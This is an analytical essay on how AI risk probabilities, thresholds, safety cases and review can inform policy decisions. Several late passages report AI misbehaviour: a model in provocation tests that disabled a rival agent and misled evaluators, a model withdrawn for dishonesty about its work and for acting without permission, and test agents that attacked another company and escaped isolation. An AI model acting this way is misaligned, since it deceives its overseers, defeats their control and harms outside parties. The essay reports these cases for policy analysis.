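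A policymaker can use a range to judge whether the uncertainty affects her choice. Suppose that for $10 million she can prevent an AI-assisted attack that would cost $1 billion. If she wants to minimise average losses, she should pay if the probability of the attack is above 1%. She should therefore pay if her range is 2% to 20%, but a range of 0.1% to 20% includes probabilities on both sides of 1%, and she still has to pay or refuse. If she refuses, she is acting as though the probability were below 1%, even if she won't say so. If she always plans for the top of the range, she is acting as though it were 20%.

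She could get an average by saying how likely each value in the range is. Lohn objects that such distributions impose a structure that analysts can rarely justify. If every probability between 0.1% and 20% is equally likely, the average is about 10%. If the likelihood is instead spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that the true value is as likely to be between 0.1% and 1% as between 1% and 10%, the average is about 3.8%. These averages differ a lot, but both are above 1%. Adding an assumption here gives her an answer that the range alone could not, and she can check whether other reasonable assumptions would change it.

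Pearl notes that ranges calculated from incomplete knowledge tend to be too broad to be very informative, though they help show where knowledge is missing. Very wide ranges can also make it impossible to learn from evidence. If we allow any probability of catastrophe from 0 to 100%, evidence that multiplies the odds by ten still leaves a range of 0 to 100%. To learn from the evidence, we have to rule out some starting probabilities first.

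### Rating the evidence separately

Lohn quotes Terje Aven, a former president of the Society for Risk Analysis, who wants to replace probability with uncertainty in the definition of risk. A less drastic option is to keep the probability and add a rating of the evidence behind it, in line with Friedman and Zeckhauser's distinction between probability and confidence.

Sarma and colleagues do something similar for the signals that people use to predict AGI. They rate the robustness of trends in computing power and investment as high, and that of predictions of specific dates as weak. They call a signal robust if it is consistent and independent of other signals. A reader who saw only the word "high" might mistake it for a rating of how accurately the signal predicts when AGI will arrive.

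A rating like this can help a policymaker decide whether to wait. Suppose two risks are each estimated at 5%, one from decades of records and the other from a new argument that researchers have hardly examined. A year of research might move the second estimate to 0.5% or 30% but would barely change the first. If waiting would do little harm, it makes sense to study the second risk before spending heavily on it.

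If she has to act today, it is much less clear what to do with the rating. There is no agreed way to compare a 5% risk based on weak evidence with a 2% risk based on strong evidence. If she treats the 5% as smaller because its evidence is weak, she may be counting the weakness twice, since the forecaster may already have lowered the estimate for that reason. Weak evidence can also mean that the true risk is higher than the estimate.

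### Planning without agreed probabilities

Sarma and colleagues recommend a method that military planners use. The planners choose scenarios that are plausible, would have serious consequences and need preparation, then work out how to respond. They prepare for a war over Taiwan, for example, without first agreeing on its probability. Applied to AI, the method means preparing for several possible futures, including one in which AGI arrives within a few years.

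Some policies would be useful in almost any scenario, and others depend on a forecast. Sarma and colleagues put technical expertise in government and the ability to test AI systems in the first group. Strict near-term safety rules make sense mainly if AGI is close, while waiting to see how AI affects jobs assumes there is time. A single probability of catastrophe would not show which policies depend on a forecast.

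Planners can also decide in advance what would make them reconsider. Sarma and colleagues suggest two triggers: AI completing software projects that take several weeks without help, and AI automating more than half of AI research. They advise against tying automatic responses to these events, because AI has already passed milestones that once seemed remarkable and policy changed little. Avoiding automatic responses leaves room for judgement, but also makes it easier for officials to ignore a trigger when it occurs.

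Preparation can also do harm. Sarma and colleagues warn that premature rules could favour large companies over small ones and discourage useful research, and that nobody can count the inventions that people never pursued. They also say that a common argument, that preparing too little would be far worse than preparing too much, could justify almost any amount of spending on safety if taken to extremes. Probabilities normally limit such arguments, because a terrible outcome counts for less if it is very unlikely.

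Scenario planning still involves rough judgements of probability, since calling a scenario "plausible" says something about how likely it is. An agency with the resources to prepare for only three scenarios out of ten also has to decide which seven to neglect. *Dark Speculation* (2025) therefore proposes that people first invent detailed catastrophes, because nobody can list everything that advanced AI might do. Analysts would then estimate the probability of each catastrophe and the losses it would cause, and the process would repeat. Starting with stories may reveal dangers that a forecaster would never have been asked about. But the probabilities will be no more reliable than other estimates of unprecedented events, and a vivid story may make them too high.

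## What decisions can AI risk estimates support?

A risk estimate can be far from the truth and still lead to the right decision. We can often work out how large an error would have to be to change the decision, even when nobody knows how accurate the estimate is.

### Paying for a safeguard

Suppose a government expects criminals using AI to steal $200 million from its citizens next year. A safeguard that costs $50 million and halves the losses would save $100 million. If the true loss were only $100 million, the safeguard would save $50 million and break even. It therefore pays for itself within a year unless the government's estimate is more than twice the true loss.

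The claim that the safeguard halves the loss is also an estimate. The table shows the first-year net gain if either number is wrong.

| True loss without the safeguard | Net gain if it halves the loss | Net gain if it cuts the loss by a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| $400 million | $150 million | $50 million |
| $200 million | $50 million | 0 |
| $100 million | 0 | −$25 million |
| $50 million | −$25 million | −$37.5 million |

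A twofold margin is small for this subject. In SaferAI's work on cybercrime, human and simulated experts sometimes differed more than tenfold about how much AI raises the risk. But safeguards often last longer than a year. If the government pays the $50 million once and the safeguard works for five years, the government breaks even at a true loss of $20 million a year, a tenth of the estimate. The government can lose at most $50 million on the safeguard, so it is reasonable to act on a rough number.

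### When the choice depends on the probability

Estimates of extinction risk differ by much more than tenfold. With eight billion people alive, a 0.01% chance of extinction amounts to 800,000 expected deaths, and a 1% chance amounts to 80 million.

Suppose a treaty to slow AI development would cost the world $5 trillion and cut the probability of extinction this century by a tenth. Suppose also that governments will pay up to $10 million for each expected death they prevent.

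| Probability of extinction without the treaty | Expected deaths prevented | Most that governments would pay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 800 | $8 billion |
| 0.01% | 80,000 | $800 billion |
| 0.38% (the tournament's superforecasters) | 3 million | $30 trillion |
| 1% | 8 million | $80 trillion |

The break-even probability is about 0.06%, so governments should reject the treaty at 0.01% and sign it at 1%. The superforecasters' 0.38% and the AI experts' 3% are both above break-even, so governments should sign whichever group is right. If a sceptic who says one in a million is right, they should reject it.

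The result depends equally on how much the treaty reduces the risk. If the treaty removed only a thousandth of the risk instead of a tenth, the break-even probability would be about 6%. Narayanan and Kapoor think restricting AI would probably increase the risk. If they are right, a higher P(doom) is a reason to oppose the treaty.

The case for cheap measures depends less on the probability. A $100 million testing programme that removed a thousandth of the risk would be worth up to $8 billion if the risk were 0.01%, and $80 million, close to its cost, if the risk were one in a million.

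### Pascal's wager

The seventeenth-century French mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that we should live as though God exists, because even a small chance of infinite happiness outweighs any finite loss. Some people object that the case for spending money to reduce extinction risk has the same form. If the stakes are high enough, multiplying them by even a small probability can justify almost anything.

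The objection is strongest when the calculation includes future generations. If we expect a million billion people to live after us, reducing the probability of extinction by one in a trillion counts for as much as saving a thousand people for certain. Anyone who described a large enough disaster could then claim our money, however far-fetched the disaster.

The usual reply to the charge of Pascal's reasoning is that a 1% chance is not tiny. Few people would board an aircraft with a 1% chance of crashing, and few would accuse someone who refused of Pascal's reasoning. The treaty example also included only people alive today, so the case for acting at 1% doesn't depend on enormous numbers of future people.

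This reply assumes that the risk is around 1%, so it doesn't answer critics who say that figure has no sound basis. Even if the total risk is 1%, a single donor or company might be able to change it by only one in a billion, and the objection would then still apply to their decision.

Ignoring all probabilities below some cutoff doesn't solve the problem, because small risks add up. Suppose every AI company ignores any risk of one in a million or less. If 10,000 model releases each add a one in a million chance of catastrophe, the total risk is about 1%, but no company had to consider any of it.

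### Limits set in advance

Many regulators set a risk threshold, a level of estimated risk above which an activity must stop or become safer, instead of repeating a cost-benefit calculation for every decision. Aviation is a well-known model. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites an American limit of one in a billion per flight-hour on the chance of a failure that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely.

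Experience alone could hardly show that an aircraft meets this limit. By the rule of three, it would take three billion flight-hours without such a failure, or 1,000 years for a fleet of 1,000 aircraft each flying 3,000 hours a year. Manufacturers therefore have to rely largely on calculations from the failure rates of parts. Nobody can yet calculate a neural network's failure rate this way.

An estimate that a system meets a risk limit doesn't guarantee that it will do so in practice. According to Behrens and Özcan's *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires operators to show that the chance of damage to a reactor's core is below one in 10,000 per reactor-year. The world's reactors have had at least one meltdown per 5,000 reactor-years, twice the US limit, although most of those accidents happened under other regulators.

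AI developers mostly use capability thresholds, which describe what a system can do. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI doesn't release a model with "High" capability until safeguards sufficiently minimise the associated risks. A model with "Critical" capability needs such safeguards during development too. In September 2026, OpenAI designated GPT-6 Astra its first Critical model for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance.

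Koessler and colleagues think developers should keep capability thresholds as the main trigger for safeguards, because capability tests are more reliable than risk estimates. But they complain that companies have mostly asked whether a capability could cause large-scale harm, not how likely that harm is. A company might then limit a capability that criminals would rarely use more strictly than one they would use constantly.

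One proposal is for companies to set an acceptable level of risk and then use a risk model to find the capability at which an AI system would exceed it. Suppose a new system may add at most 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of a major cyberattack. A risk model predicts that systems able to solve easy, medium and hard hacking tasks would add 0.02, 0.08 and 0.5 points. The company would require new safeguards before a system could solve the hard tasks. But if the model's estimates are five times too low, a system that solves medium tasks already adds 0.4 points, and the safeguards would come too late.

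This is why Koessler and colleagues want risk estimates to inform decisions without determining them. Expert judgement and principles of safe design, such as having several independent protections, would also influence the capability threshold. A company whose estimate exceeded a risk threshold might have to tell its board or a regulator, or run more tests, instead of stopping automatically. Risk estimates could be given more weight if they became more reliable.

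### How much risk, and from whom?

A threshold means little until someone decides which dangers it covers. American regulators used to limit each of three dangers from a rocket launch (debris, toxic gas and blast) to 30 in a million. They later replaced these limits with a single limit of 100 in a million, which barely changed the permitted total. If they had instead divided the same dangers into 30 categories and kept the old limit for each, the permitted total would have risen tenfold.

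The same problem arises when several companies build AI. If five companies are each allowed to create a 0.1% chance of catastrophe every year, the chance of at least one catastrophe in ten years is about 5%, assuming the risks are independent. A government that considers 5% too high would have to lower each company's limit or set a total limit and divide it among them.

An estimate's usefulness also depends on the time period it covers. Koessler and colleagues suggest that twelve months might suit companies' yearly planning, but note that making a biological weapon may take several years. A company could correctly report almost no risk for the next year even if its model was helping someone start such a project.

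Regulators in other industries have not agreed on an acceptable level of risk, so there is no standard to copy for AI. In a survey that Koessler and colleagues cite, regulators' limits on the yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people range from one in a million to one in 100 billion. Some of these limits apply to chemicals in transport and others to fixed installations, but the range suggests that regulators are making political choices as well as technical ones. AI companies still largely set their own limits. In the industries that Behrens and Özcan studied, governments usually set the limits and companies must then prove that they comply.

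*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos et al., 2025) reports on a meeting in Oxford where participants tried to turn these ideas into a common standard. A risk tier is a band of expected harm with safety measures decided in advance. The participants wanted numerical tiers where the evidence supports them, as it may in cybersecurity, which has a history of attacks and a system for reporting them. Where the range of error would be unacceptably wide, they preferred tiers based on scenarios. For damage to people's fundamental rights, for instance, a partial version of a scenario might define a lower tier and the full version the highest. Where even scenarios didn't work, they would fall back on tiers based on capabilities.

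The participants also proposed safety buffers to prevent measurement errors from placing a dangerous system in a lower tier. For example, if the limit is one in 10,000 and estimates could be ten times too low, a company should have to show a risk below one in 100,000. This works for modest errors. If an estimate could be 1,000 times too low, the company would have to show a risk below one in ten million, and no current method could show this for a new AI system. The buffer would then act as a ban. A ban might be the right policy, but a government should adopt it openly.

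Some of the memo's writers, including Murray, Wisakanto and Schuett, had also worked on the risk models and threshold proposals it draws on. Its support for numerical tiers is therefore weak evidence that people outside this group would agree.

They disagreed more about how companies should meet the limits than about who should choose them. A risk budget lets a company choose any mix of safeguards that brings the estimated risk below the limit. Alternatively, a regulator could require particular safeguards whatever they cost. A budget is cheaper if the estimates are sound, but a company could choose safeguards that look effective only in its own risk model. Fixed requirements make more sense for protections that are plainly needed, such as measures to stop thieves from copying a model.

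### Ratings in words

The EU AI Act, as Koessler and colleagues quote it, requires companies' measures against the large-scale risks of general-purpose AI to be proportionate and to consider "their severity and probability". This wording doesn't require a percentage, since a company can consider probability by calling a harm unlikely. Caputo and colleagues report that a draft of the EU's code of practice called for risk tiers. OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to explain how its practices align with the code. The framework covers the models OpenAI has released and some that it uses only internally, where they might get around human oversight.

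In February 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings "very low", and in August it raised the rating to "low". ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ*, a Japanese news report, links the change to tests of Claude Mythos 5. In controlled experiments designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model shut down a competing AI agent and misled evaluators about its work.

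Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports the August rating with a series of smaller claims, also in words. Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that a model has severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has found, and "somewhat likely" that something would mitigate the catastrophic harm if one did. Someone who reads only these ratings might take them to mean 1% and 70%, which leaves a 0.3% chance of misalignment that nothing mitigates. Another reader might take them to mean 10% and 55%, which leaves a 4.5% chance, fifteen times as high.

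Anthropic's "low" and OpenAI's "Critical" also aren't comparable, because "low" describes risk after accounting for safeguards and "Critical" describes capability. A model could be both Critical and low-risk if its safeguards were good enough, so the two labels are not a sound basis for ranking the companies.

A risk rating also matters less if no action depends on it. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi describes the policy behind Anthropic's risk reports as a plan of action with few real commitments. Another critic, Nathan Calvin, objected that the policy dropped earlier promises to slow down or stop if the company could not provide enough assurance about risk. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Flexibility is useful when estimates are poor, because a fixed rule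 could halt a safe project. But it also lets a company decide that a risk is acceptable after seeing a higher risk estimate. Koessler and colleagues hope to prevent this by setting thresholds beforehand.

### Safety cases

A company can also make a safety case, an argument that outsiders can check. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. British nuclear operators must submit one that covers the possible hazards and shows that reducing the risk further would cost far more than it was worth.

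*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) takes "safe enough" to mean that a system doesn't pose unacceptable risk, so a safety case still requires someone to decide how much risk is acceptable. But a safety case can combine test results, engineering arguments and probabilities, and readers can see which part of the argument each one supports.

In September 2026, OpenAI said that structured safety documentation should be required before a company continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour can emerge as models become more capable.

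OpenAI's guidelines include isolating models during training, monitoring them live and automatically pausing a run when a model misbehaves. Under the guidelines, developers should also track whether models recognise when they are being tested, and set levels of test recognition that would block progress. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of a model inside or outside the company.

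OpenAI had gone further by November. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before release. The company also thinks frontier training should have no live internet access for now. But OpenAI sets these rules itself and decides whether its evidence is good enough.

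OpenAI has already used test results to make an expensive decision without an agreed probability of catastrophe. In September, it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did worse than GPT-6 Astra at being honest with users about what it had done and at getting permission before going ahead with tasks. The company's head of safety systems gave these reasons in an interview quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. A comparison like this can justify keeping the older model without showing that it is safe.

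### Estimates that have to pass

A company that needs a risk estimate below a certain level has a reason to produce one. Koessler and colleagues warn that companies could exploit the subjectivity of risk estimates to get the result they want, with "an added veneer of plausibility". For example, if a catastrophe requires five steps and each has a 40% chance, the overall risk is 1.02%, but at 39% each, it is 0.90%. A company with a 1% limit could pass by lowering every estimate by one percentage point, and no reviewer could show that 39% was wrong.

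A company can also get a low risk estimate by choosing a convenient baseline. Suppose five companies are about to release equally dangerous models. If each uses a baseline that already includes the other four models, each may find that its own adds almost no risk. All five estimates could be correct given those baselines, even if the five models together increased risk substantially. Koessler and colleagues therefore want regulators to define the baseline.

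The commercial stakes are large. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #86* that Anthropic raised more than $81 billion when it first sold shares to the public in November, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. They are not neutral, because their organisation, the Center for AI Safety, led a public statement criticising the company's risk-taking. But even if Anthropic is honest, there is reason to worry about a company grading risks when a bad grade could cost it so much money. NASA's managers had less money at stake when they presented a design target as an estimate of the Shuttle's risk.

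One proposed remedy is to divide the estimate among several assessors. For a biological attack, one person would estimate how much AI helps with the idea, another how much it helps with getting materials, and so on through release. No single assessor could then easily steer the total. But this risks the multiple-stage fallacy unless each assessor knows exactly what to assume about the earlier steps.

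Outside review is a better check if the reviewers have enough access and independence. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the August rating on behalf of METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They describe their review as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part of the review, but it did neither, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. According to thezvi's summary, METR questions the methodology but agrees that the risk is low.

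A review that relies on Anthropic's own report gives more assurance than Anthropic's word alone, but much less than nuclear regulation, where inspectors visit the plant and can withdraw its licence. Reviewers can find a bad argument in the report more easily than a fact it leaves out. Governments could also add information that companies lack, such as intelligence about how many groups want to carry out an attack.

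Publishing the assumptions behind an estimate lets other people notice when one turns out to be false. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's summary, Anthropic disclosed in its August report that a filter against dangerous chemical and biological requests had a gap that the company missed for eleven months. It then revised its earlier assessment of that risk for the worse. If a hypothetical filter stops 99% of the dangerous requests it checks, but a tenth of them never reach it, nearly 11% get through, and an estimate that assumed 1% is too low by a factor of about eleven.

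Incidents can also test assumptions. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI says the attack showed why it should not rely on isolation alone to contain its most capable models. If one analyst had put the chance of such an escape that year at 0.1% and another at 10%, the attack would favour the second estimate by 100 to one. Neither figure is the chance of a catastrophe, but anyone who had used the 0.1% as a step in a larger risk model would have good reason to recalculate the total.
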